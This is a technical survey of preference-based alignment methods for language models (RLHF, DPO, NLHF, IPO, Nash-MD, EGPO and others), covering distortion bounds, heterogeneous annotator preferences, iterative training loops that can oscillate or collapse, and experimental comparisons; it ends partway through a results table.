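According to Brandl and Brandt, no non-random rule can satisfy both population-consistency and Condorcet-consistency (following the majority). With three options, the conflict appears with at most nine voters. Maximal lotteries satisfy both because they can randomise.

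The property doesn't cover cases where the groups want different things. In those cases, unpenalised NLHF produces the outcome the majority prefers, even if the minority cares far more.

### Why average utility stays hidden

To account for strength of preference, a method would need each response's average value to users. The earlier example of tied responses showed that one comparison per user may not reveal this average, however many users answer.

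Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that if there are at least two types of user and preferences depend continuously on utility, no method can in general learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Asking about more pairs doesn't necessarily help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two populations answer every question with the same probabilities, their anonymous yes-or-no data have the same distribution at any sample size.

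Several answers from the same user can reveal which response a minority strongly prefers. In the earlier population where all responses tied, 19.9% of users valued A at 5 and B at 0, and the other 80.1% valued A at 0 and B at 0.5. Suppose each user compares A with B more than once, and the answers are independent. After two comparisons, 31% of users have chosen A both times and 31% have chosen B both times. These percentages would be the same if B were the minority's favourite. After three, 23.8% have always chosen A and 19.3% have always chosen B. With enough users, this difference identifies A as the minority's favourite.

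Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions are needed in general. If a user chooses A in W out of d comparisons, one of their estimators takes the utility gap to be

$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,\quad H_0=0.$$

The estimator's average over repeated trials is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true gap. The missing terms shrink exponentially with d, so the number of repetitions per user only has to grow with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. Provably, no method can do better than this logarithmic growth. A more obvious estimator, which cuts off estimates outside the possible range, needs repetitions in proportion to 1/Δ².

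Many datasets lack even a few repeated answers from the same person to the same question. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release of LM Arena, where the public compares language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one question. It is also doubtful that repeated answers would be independent, because a person who sees the same pair three times will probably remember their first answer. If a person gave the same answer every time, the repetitions could not be used to measure how strongly they feel.

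### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves, in the worst possible population. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The number β sets how reliably users choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

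With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At β = 5 this is 2.53. The population where all responses tied comes close to it, because A is worth 2.48 times as much on average as any other response and no method can tell which response is A. The bound still applies to RLHF and NLHF when users make several comparisons each.

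NLHF achieves exactly this bound. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. At β = 5, for any two policies,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;1.25\,\bar u(\pi)-0.493\,\bar u(\pi'),$$

where ū is average utility. The larger number is the slope of the curve at a gap of zero, and the smaller is its average slope between zero and the largest possible gap. NLHF's policy wins at least half its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times NLHF's.

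For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, because RLHF compares responses only indirectly, through the sampled opponents. The guarantees at β = 5 are:

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL constraint | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | 2.53 |
| KL constraint, responses drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with β | 2.53 |
| KL constraint, responses paired in a correlated way | No bound | 2.53 |

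The constraint is a fixed limit on KL divergence from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's guarantee also holds under the usual KL penalty, provided NLHF's policy is compared only with policies at least as close to the reference policy.

A numerical version of their construction shows how the constraint hurts RLHF. Suppose 97% of users value an excellent response at 1, a fair one at 0.2 and a niche one at 0, while the other 3% value the niche response at 1 and the rest at 0. The excellent response makes up 99% of the responses sampled for comparison, so nearly every comparison is against it. The niche response beats it 3.6% of the time and the fair response only 3.2%, so RLHF ranks the niche response above the fair one. If the reference policy almost never gives the excellent response, the constraint can prevent RLHF from choosing it. RLHF then chooses the niche response,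 which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the fair response. NLHF favours the fair response, which 71% of users prefer to the niche one.

This failure occurs only when the sampled responses differ widely from those the policy can give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found that RLHF's loss is moderate when the difference isn't extreme. Correlated pairs seem a more practical worry, since developers often pair responses deliberately, as Olmo 3's did. Distortion also measures performance on the worst-case population, so NLHF's lower distortion doesn't make it better in every case. If the 40% who rank A last in the main example dislike it strongly enough, RLHF's choice of B gives users higher average utility than NLHF's choice of A.

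### Guarantees for each group

A method with low distortion for the whole population can still serve a particular group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this by letting the policy depend on which groups the user belongs to. Developers specify the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several. The algorithm, GLHF, maintains a distribution over responses for each group, combines the distributions for the user's groups, and updates them from a single comparison per user.

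As the amount of data grows, GLHF approaches NLHF's distortion bound in every named group at once. Each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If almost all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the constraint allows it, the group's distortion approaches one.

The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Suppose there are four responses, ten groups and no KL constraint. With a million adaptively chosen comparisons, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that, in a group with a tenth of the users, no fixed policy beats GLHF's policy in more than about 58% of comparisons. This is a weak guarantee for so much data, though GLHF may perform much better in practice. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated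 comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF.

Knowing annotators' groups helps only if group membership is informative about their preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it isn't, the original lower bound still applies.

### Consistency at the price of discarding data

Shirali and colleagues set a stricter goal than a bounded loss. They want a single policy that converges to the one with the highest average utility after subtracting the usual KL penalty. They use the average because comparisons determine each type's scores only up to a constant. Adding ten points to all of one type's scores doesn't change its answers, but it can change which type is worst off, and therefore which policy a rule protecting the worst-off type would choose. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores avoid this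 ambiguity, and the plain average weights people equally.

Since anonymous labels can't identify the average, they suppose that one annotator of every type labels each pair. If K equally common types score y above z by Δ₁, …, Δ_K, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y)}{P(\text{all prefer } z)}=e^{\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_K}.$$

The log-odds among unanimous verdicts are therefore K times the average gap. A version of DPO that uses only those verdicts, with its scores multiplied by K, converges to the right policy. With two types and gaps of 5 and −0.5, for example, 38% of verdicts are unanimous, and these favour y by 90 to 1. The logarithm of 90 is 4.5, twice the average gap of 2.25.

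Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator, every consistent loss that acts directly on the policy must ignore any verdict that isn't unanimous. This can discard almost all the data. If ten types each split evenly on a pair, only one verdict in 512 is unanimous. So in this setting a DPO-style method can't be both consistent and data-efficient.

Developers can avoid the conflict by fitting a separate reward model for each annotator type and averaging the scores. This uses every label, but it requires knowing each annotator's type and training many models. A less demanding correction to DPO needs only two labels from the same annotator. It estimates how much the score gap between two responses varies across annotators and adjusts for this, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

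In a test with three simulated annotator types who preferred different response lengths, Llama 3 8B tuned with ordinary DPO matched the true average ranking on 67.4% of pairs. The consistent loss raised this to 71.7%. But the labels for the consistent loss came from asking all three types repeatedly until they agreed, so the test doesn't show that the method would do better with the same amount of labelling.

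### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues aim instead for population-proportional alignment. If 30% of annotators rank a response first, the policy should give that response about 30% of the time. Choosing a random annotator and giving that person's favourite would achieve this exactly, but a preference table doesn't determine how many annotators rank each response first. In the table for A, B and C, for instance, C's share of first places could be anything from zero to 10%.

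The table limits the share of annotators who can rank each response first. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each alternative, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest preference probability. The limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, or 50%, 41% and 9%. C gets 9% because the table allows up to 10% of annotators to rank it first, although nobody in the original population does.

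The proportional policy changes gradually with the annotator mix, and it limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't use misreporting to raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. But no proportional method can always choose the Condorcet winner. In a test on rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy won 60% of comparisons with a random choice, while RLHF won 78% and NLHF won 77%.

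No method based on the preference table can guarantee every group in every population more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of responses. With 100 responses, that limit is 2%. The method is also sensitive to copies. If someone adds an exact copy of A, the combined probability of A and its copy is 65%, up from 50% for A alone.

### Whose interests does each target favour?

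Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the targets come apart. Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths. One values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another at 0, 1 and 4, and the last at 0, 1 and 0. Without a KL penalty, the targets lead to these results:

| Target | Summary given | Average utility | Users it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
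| Highest average utility | Long or short | 1.33 | Those with strong preferences |
| Borda score (RLHF, equal sampling) | Medium | 1.00 | Those content with a compromise |
| No policy wins on average (NLHF) | Medium | 1.00 | Majorities, however narrow |
| Proportional to first choices | Each about a third of the time | 1.22 | Every first-choice group, by size |
| Best for each known group | Each type's favourite | 3.00 | Members of the groups developers name |

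NLHF produces medium-length summaries because 50.3% of users prefer them to either alternative. Two thirds of users would benefit much more from a different length, but they disagree about which one.

Similar conflicts appear in survey data. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of Republicans, Democrats and others from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The option with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Across 1,519 Pew questions, changing how often each option was sampled could change the Borda ranking in 20% and the top option in 9%.

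Maximising average utility requires a common scale for different people's preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, that scale comes from how consistently people answer. An annotator who checks every response carefully and nearly always picks the slightly better one therefore appears to have stronger preferences than one who cares deeply but answers in a hurry. Maximising average utility measured this way would give the careful annotator more influence.

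## What happens when the model's own outputs become the new data?

Developers often collect new comparisons of a tuned model's own responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes a standard loop for DPO: tune the model, generate new pairs, label them, and tune again with the latest model as the reference policy. One motive is coverage, since new rounds can bring in good responses that the first dataset lacked. A DPO training step directly raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often in the data than the current policy's scores predict, and it doesn't directly change the probability of a response missing from the data.

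The loop also breaks an assumption behind the usual convergence arguments, that the sampling distribution stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. In the loop, each round's sampling distribution depends on the previous round's policy, and therefore on the labels that shaped that policy. The policy may converge, but it can also cycle indefinitely or collapse onto a single response.

### Can a preference model be kept between rounds?

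Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF suits the loop better than RLHF. When the responses change, RLHF's reward model no longer matches the data and needs "complete relearning". Developers can keep using NLHF's preference model and only have to extend it with new comparisons.

In the example of A, B and C, a first round of RLHF with equal sampling, τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy produces a model that gives B 95% of the time and A nearly all the rest. If developers draw the second round's pairs from this model, almost every comparison between different responses is A against B. A reward model fitted only to the new data gives A a reward 0.20 higher than B's, because 55% of annotators prefer A, and the next policy gives A 88% of the time. If the developers had kept the old reward model, the policy would have continued to give mostly B. An unrestricted preference model has the correct preference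 between A and B from the first round, and the new labels only make its estimate more precise.

The claim depends on the same premises as the invariance argument, including a stable annotator population. Under Bradley–Terry, a well-estimated reward model can also stay in use. Limited capacity is a further problem, because training on the new pairs can worsen a preference model's predictions for old ones. In the example, the second round provides almost no information about C, so developers need to keep the old comparisons or avoid overwriting what the model learned from them.

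"Complete relearning" also overstates the cost of RLHF's problem. Developers can refit a reward model without buying the old labels again, because those labels remain valid answers from the same annotators. They do have to decide how much weight to give the old pairs. If they pool the two rounds, A overtakes B only once comparisons of A with B are more than three times as common as comparisons of either with C. With a preference model, they don't have to make that decision. Munos and colleagues don't test the claim over several rounds of data collection.

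### A model of the loop

Chen and colleagues analyse a loop in which every round ends at the exact solution of IPO, the method that maximises the win rate against the sampling distribution minus a KL penalty. Two numbers between zero and one describe how far the loop feeds on itself. The first, λ, is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed distribution π₀. The second, α, is how closely the reference policy follows the current one. The update is

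$$\mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0,$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\;\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_z \mu_t(z)\,P(y\succ z)\Big).$$

The sum is the Borda score of y against this round's responses. With α = 0 the original reference policy stays in place, and with α = 1 each round's policy becomes the next round's reference.

Suppose α is below one and the policy stops changing, so that the same π appears on both sides. Rearranging gives

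$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Borda}(y)}{\tau(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Refreshing the reference policy therefore has the same resting points as keeping it fixed and weakening the penalty from τ to τ(1−α). With α = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 eventually acts like one of 0.01, which developers may not expect if they chose τ for a single round.

When all the responses come from the current policy (λ = 1), the Borda score becomes the win probability against the policy itself, and the resting point is NLHF's penalised equilibrium. Repeated rounds can therefore correct a mistake that IPO makes in a single round. In the example, with τ = 0.1 and a fixed, uniform reference policy, the first round gives B 64% of the time and A 33%. Because this policy rarely produces C, which was the source of B's advantage, the second round gives A 58% and B 40%. The loop settles at 55%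 for A, 40% for B and 5% for C, the same as NLHF. If the reference policy is instead replaced every round, A overtakes B in the third round, reaches 98% by the tenth and keeps rising, although 40% of annotators rank A last.

### Circling

The loop doesn't always reach its resting point. Take three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability ½ + a, and let π₀ and the original reference policy be even. By symmetry, the even mixture is a resting point. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

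$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

If a policy gives one response slightly too often, the response that beats it looks good. The next round then produces that second response too often, which favours whichever response beats the second. When the penalty is weak, each correction overshoots.

For a two-to-one cycle (a = 1/6) with a fixed reference policy and all responses drawn from the current policy, the loop circles when τ is below 0.096. If α is 0.9, this threshold rises to 0.22. If the reference policy is replaced completely each round, the loop circles however strong the penalty is, unless the compared responses come entirely from the fixed distribution.

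They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any start, for any preference table:

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1.$$

The norm measures how far the table as a whole departs from even splits. For the two-to-one cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1, the condition holds when τ is above 0.144, not far from the 0.096 at which circling begins. The condition is much less useful when there are many responses. A developer who has 100 responses and doesn't know the table would need τ of about 25, and a single round of IPO at that strength can change the odds between two responses by at most 4%. The requirement is milder if most pairs are exact ties. If each response has at most d comparisons that are not ties, α + λd/(4τ) < 1 is enough.

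### Collapse

Cycles aren't needed for trouble. If preferences are strongly transitive, a response that ranks higher does at least as well against every opponent, so the loop favours it in every round. For two responses, let L be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and G the difference between their Borda scores. Then

$$L_{t+1}=\alpha L_t+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{G_t}{\tau}.$$

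With α = 1, every round adds G/τ and nothing pulls L back. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy then tends to give only the best response, provided each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. This would happen even if the compared responses always came from the same fixed source. Ten such rounds with τ = 1 give exactly the same policy as one round with τ = 0.1. The collapse therefore comes from repeatedly moving the anchor and doesn't require the model to judge its own outputs.

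With α below one, the policy keeps some probability on every response but can still come close to collapse. For an even reference policy, the theorem guarantees that the best response's probability eventually stays above

$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\lambda\delta/(2\tau(1-\alpha))\big)-1},$$

where δ is (1−λ) times the smallest Borda gap between neighbouring responses, measured against π₀. Take Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, an even π₀, λ = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.9. The guarantee is 91%, and the actual figure is practically 100%. At λ = 1 the factor (1−λ) makes δ zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a loop that samples only from the current policy, even though such a loop can concentrate just as much.

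Chen and colleagues say that a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent this, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. That seems too strong for α below one. At the resting point, L equals L_ref plus G/(τ(1−α)), so the original reference policy still contributes its full amount however many rounds have passed. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one of two responses, but the reference policy makes the other 100 times as likely. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0, the worse response ends up about ten times as likely as the better one. With α = 0.5 the two end up about equally likely, and with α = 0.9 the model almost always gives the better one. The preference data outweigh the reference policy when the penalty is effectively weak, which developers can control.

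### DPO in the same loop

For DPO, the Borda scores in the update give way to the scores that best fit the round's comparisons. Chen and colleagues find the same behaviours: oscillation under cycles, concentration under strongly transitive preferences, and complete collapse when α = 1. For the three-response cycle, the condition for oscillation becomes

$$\alpha^2+\frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}\ge 1,$$

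so with a fixed reference policy and λ = 1, the two-to-one cycle makes DPO circle at any τ up to 0.385, four times the threshold for IPO. This looks like a serious weakness, but it mostly reflects a difference in units. Near an even split, a small difference in win probability corresponds to a score gap four times as large, so DPO moves about as far at a given τ as IPO does at a quarter of it.

The proven safe region is far smaller for DPO than for IPO. With three responses, a uniform π₀, half the responses drawn from the current policy, and a fixed reference policy, the sufficient condition is τ above 72 for DPO and above 0.25 for IPO. DPO may well settle under much weaker penalties, but nobody has proved this in general.

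When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reference policy is fixed, DPO's fitted scores do not depend on which responses the policy samples. With unlimited labels, the first round of training therefore reaches RLHF's solution, and later rounds on the model's own outputs do not change it.

### Simulations on rated responses

Chen and colleagues ran both loops on the strongly transitive and cyclic HelpSteer tables described earlier, which cover about two thirds of the 7,497 sets of four responses they drew from the dataset. Each IPO run started from an even policy and lasted 3,000 rounds. Each round of the simulations computes the exact optimum from a known table, without using a language model.

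On the cyclic tables, the average size of the swings grew with α and with λ/τ, though it varied widely between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, raising either quantity drove the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, almost to zero. Both results fit the theory, but one of the illustrative runs fits less well. Chen and colleagues report that the policy never settles on a cyclic table with α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, but linearising the update around the resting point suggests that the swings shrink by about a tenth each round.

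The main IPO results also provide little evidence about the effect of sampling from the current policy. Chen and colleagues held λ at 0.5 and changed λ/τ by changing τ, so they varied the penalty. When they varied λ separately, a higher λ made the oscillations stronger, as predicted. But on the strongly transitive tables it slightly raised the average final entropy for both IPO and DPO, contrary to the warning in the paper's main text.

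For example, suppose response A beats B with 51% of the votes and C with 90%, while B beats C with 70%. A's advantage over B then comes almost entirely from their results against C. With τ = 0.1 and a fixed, uniform reference policy, a loop that always samples uniformly ends up producing A 66% of the time and B 32%. A loop that samples from its own policy soon produces C only rarely, and ends at 52% for A and 45% for B. So sampling from the current policy can make the result more or less diverse, depending on which responses the leading one gets its wins against. Weak penalties and frequent changes of reference policy cause collapse more reliably.

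### Algorithms built to reach the equilibrium

Self-play trains a policy against its own latest version. In the preference game without a KL penalty, the policy circles the equilibrium for the reason given above. If each response in the cycle is preferred two to one over the next and the step size is 1, each step takes the policy about 0.5% further from the even mixture, so a small deviation doubles in about 150 steps. The average of all the policies can still converge to the equilibrium, but using it would mean storing and running every past language model.

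Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the latest policy converges by itself. Before each step, it mixes the current policy with the reference policy, and then improves on the mixture by playing against it:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta_t\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

Here η_t is the step size. Self-play in the penalised game starts from the same mixture but plays against π_t. Replacing that opponent with the mixture, as Nash-MD does, reduces the rotation as well as pulling the policy back. Take a two-to-one cycle with an even reference policy, τ = 0.05 and a step size of 10. Near the equilibrium, each step of self-play increases the distance to it by 8%, while each step of Nash-MD reduces the distance by 31%.

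With step sizes of 2/(τ(t+2)), Nash-MD's policy after T steps satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)},$$

where π*_τ is the penalised equilibrium. The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how rare they are under the reference policy. It does depend heavily on the penalty. Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 takes about 80 steps with τ = 1 and 8,000 with τ = 0.1. If the step size stays constant, the guarantee levels off at 2η/τ, because the opponent always remains partly the reference policy.

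IPO was designed for a fixed dataset and has no opponent, yet it leads to the same game. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, start from IPO's loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right],$$

and draw both responses from the current policy instead of a dataset. The gradient treats the sampled pairs as given and ignores the policy's influence on which pairs appear. They prove that this "online IPO" has an average gradient in the same direction as self-play in the penalised game, and that its stationary point is NLHF's penalised equilibrium. Self-play is in turn the version of Nash-MD's practical, gradient-based form in which none of the reference policy is mixed into the opponent.

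A second method, IPO-MD, draws both responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It has the same stationary points as gradient-based Nash-MD with that mixture, although the two methods follow different gradients to reach them. For a constant mixing weight m, the mixture itself is the equilibrium of a game with the penalty raised from τ to τ/(1−m).

Online DPO does not generally share this target. With two responses, its stationary point matches the game's only if annotators are evenly split. For example, if 73% of annotators prefer one response, τ = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the policy trained with online DPO produces the preferred response 73% of the time, compared with 56% for online IPO. Drawing new data from the model therefore doesn't by itself turn a reward-based method into a game-theoretic one.

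A method with the right stationary point may still fail to reach it in training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, address this with two updates per step. The first is a trial move against the current policy. The second starts from the same point but moves against the trial policy, which accounts for the opponent's reply and damps the circling. With exact preference probabilities and a small enough step size, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. In simulations of small games, EGPO kept improving while Nash-MD with a constant step size levelled off. EGPO's advantage was largest under the weakest penalty, and plain self-play did about as well under stronger ones.

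### More steps or more labels?

These rates are in terms of the number of training steps, T, which can go to infinity without any new human judgements. Calandriello and colleagues trained their preference model on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. In a full run of 30,000 steps with 32 prompts each, that model then labels 960,000 new pairs. With enough steps, an algorithm of this kind can find the equilibrium of the learned preferences. How close this is to the equilibrium of the annotators' preferences depends on the original comparisons and on how well the preference model generalises from them to new responses.

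Zhou and colleagues separate the two kinds of error. When each step uses noisy but unbiased estimates of the win probabilities, EGPO's expected divergence from the equilibrium is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_0)\,(1-\eta\tau)^T+\frac{4\sigma^2\log(3M)}{\tau},$$

where π₀ is now the starting policy, M the number of responses and σ² a bound on the noise. More steps shrink only the first term. With 100 responses, τ = 0.1 and the largest step size the theorem allows, that term halves about every 1,400 steps. To get the second term below 0.1, annotators would have to supply about 570 labels per response at every step. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it also assumes new, independent noise each time. A learned preference model makes the same mistakes at every step, so they don't average out and instead move the equilibrium itself.

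The finite-sample simulations by Chen and colleagues have the same limitation. They drew five labels per pair and used the same table of those labels for all 3,000 rounds. If the true preference for one response is 73%, the majority of five labels favours the other response 12% of the time. In those cases, with two responses and a reference policy replaced every round, the loop would collapse onto the response that most annotators like less, and further rounds would only make that outcome more certain.

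Collecting new labels every round should correct such errors if the loop keeps producing the relevant pairs. Suppose developers wrongly estimate that 55% prefer B to A, the policy gives A only 10% of the time, τ is 0.1 and the reference policy is replaced every round. A's odds then fall by 39% per round. With 100 sampled pairs a round, developers can expect only about 50 more comparisons of A with B, however long the loop runs, unless those comparisons reverse the estimate first. Reliably detecting a 55% majority takes about 270 comparisons. If α is below one, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some minimum probability, so comparisons of A with B keep accumulating and can eventually correct the estimate. The same is true if a fixed share of the compared responses comes from a source that includes both A and B.

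## What do experiments with language models show?

NLHF's policy should depend less than RLHF's on which responses annotators compared. To test this directly, researchers could collect two sets of comparisons from the same annotators on the same prompts, changing only how often each kind of response appears. They would train an RLHF policy and an NLHF policy on each set, starting from the same reference policy, and measure how much each method's two policies differ. They would then repeat the experiment with ten and a hundred times as many comparisons.

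In the example of A, B and C, with τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, reducing C's share of the samples from a third to a tenth should raise A's probability under RLHF from 5% to 65%. More labels shouldn't close that gap, but they should make NLHF's two policies converge, with A at 55% in both. If the labels followed Bradley–Terry instead, the gap should close for both methods. If NLHF's gap stopped shrinking, the likely cause would be a preference model with too little capacity or pairs that annotators never saw.

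Win rates would measure the gap poorly. A policy that always gives A and one that always gives B never agree, yet the first wins only 55% of comparisons with the second. Counting how often each policy gives each substantive answer would be better. Researchers would also need several training runs per dataset, each with new labels and a new random seed, to see how much two policies differ when the composition of the data is the same.

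None of the language-model studies below runs this test. They all measure the quality of finished models, and none changes only the responses being compared. Procaccia and colleagues came closer in an experiment with descriptions of Paris, where they added near-copies and kept the same simulated annotators. But they compared two ways of fitting a reward model, not RLHF with NLHF, and used only one dataset size.

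Gupta and colleagues did vary the composition of the data, but in a small game with three possible answers and no language model. They raised one answer's share of the samples from 0 to 20% and compared NLHF with pessimistic versions of it. When the rare answer was poor, the version that restricts the opponent to well-covered answers did consistently well, especially at the lowest sampling rates. When the rare answer was good, plain NLHF could do well with only a little data on that answer. The comparison didn't include RLHF.

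The language-model studies also differ in whether the source of the training labels also judges the finished models. If it does, a model may score well only because it has learned that judge's quirks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, trained on labels from a reward model or a preference model and tested the results on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge. Zhang and Ranganath used one judge model for both labelling and evaluation.

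| Study | Model tuned | Training signal | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | T5X-L | Reward or preference model fitted to human labels | PaLM 2 Large |
| Zhang and Ranganath | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | A judge model, or models fitted to its labels | The same judge model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Reward or preference model | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
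| Pásztor and colleagues, main test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Five reward models | The same five models |
| Pásztor and colleagues, larger run | Tülu 3 8B | A 70-billion-parameter critic model | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Gupta and colleagues | T5 large and an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model | Reward or preference model fitted to preference data | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

### Nash-MD against RLHF on summaries

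The paper that introduced NLHF also contains the oldest of these comparisons. Munos and colleagues tuned models to summarise Reddit posts, training each for 10,000 steps. The reward model for RLHF and the preference model for NLHF both had 3 billion parameters, and the preference model was slightly more accurate on test data, at about 78% against 76%. The results depended heavily on how much of the reference policy Nash-MD mixed into the opponent:

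| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | PaLM 2 preferred the result to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

The 95% margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points, so only two of these settings clearly beat RLHF. Munos and colleagues do not claim that either approach is better. They say they did not try hard to optimise the training settings, and they point out that the two methods rely on different learned models, whose quality also affects the outcome.

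The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. Under the preference model used in training, self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time, and the best Nash-MD variant beat RLHF 76.9% of the time. Self-play's lead disappeared when PaLM 2 was the judge. The figures from the training preference model include the KL penalty, but with τ at 0.008, the penalty could explain all of self-play's drop only if RLHF's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded self-play's by more than 31. It seems more likely that self-play had partly overfitted to the preference model it was trained with.

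The best variant also beat each of the 13 other models in the PaLM 2 comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so there is no sign of a cycle at the top. Preferences between individual summaries could still form cycles, because a model's win rate averages over many prompts and responses.

### How well does training reach its target?

Zhang and Ranganath had good reason to expect objectives based on win rates to do well, because such an objective, unlike DPO's loss, tracks the win rate by definition, apart from the penalty. They trained on two dialogue datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, after relabelling both with a judge model. The judge agreed with the annotators on 68.8% of human-labelled pairs.

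Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and DPO with a strong penalty both improved the win rate by about as much as the theory predicts, but RLHF improved it by much less. To find out why, Zhang and Ranganath trained 72 variants of the win-rate objective that differed in the dataset, the penalty strength, the transformation of the preference probabilities, and the source of those probabilities (a reward model, a preference model or the judge itself). Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, but no transformation or source was consistently better. Variants with a lower training loss tended to have higher win rates (p = 0.00008), whereas the source of the probabilities had no detectable effect (p = 0.97).

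Another test gives stronger evidence than this correlation that poor optimisation was the cause, though neither proves it. RLHF's objective can be written with or without subtracting the average score of the starting model's responses. This average doesn't depend on the policy, so the optimum is the same either way, but training estimates it from one sampled response per prompt, which adds noise. Leaving out the average raised RLHF's win rate from 51.8% to 70.5% on Anthropic's data with the weakest penalty, but lowered it from 73.1% to 66.7% on OpenAssistant with a penalty strength of 0.1.

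An implementation detail can therefore decide which method looks better. With the weakest penalty on Anthropic's data, an objective that used a learned preference model directly won 69.9% of comparisons with the starting model. RLHF practically tied with that objective when the constant was dropped, but was 18 points behind when it was kept. The opponent was always the starting model, so these comparisons didn't test NLHF's equilibrium, but NLHF's training faces similar noise. Effects of this size could easily hide the effect of a change in data composition. In the example of A, B and C, such a change alters the answer completely but shifts the head-to-head win rate by only five points.

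### Better labels or a better algorithm?

Most comparisons of RLHF with NLHF change the learned model and the algorithm together. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. Their algorithm, INPO, has the policy play against its latest version in each round, while a loss similar to IPO's keeps it close to both that version and the original reference policy. They ran INPO and iterative DPO for three rounds, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, and tried each with labels from a reward model and from a preference model. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scored the results:

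| Algorithm | Labels from | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
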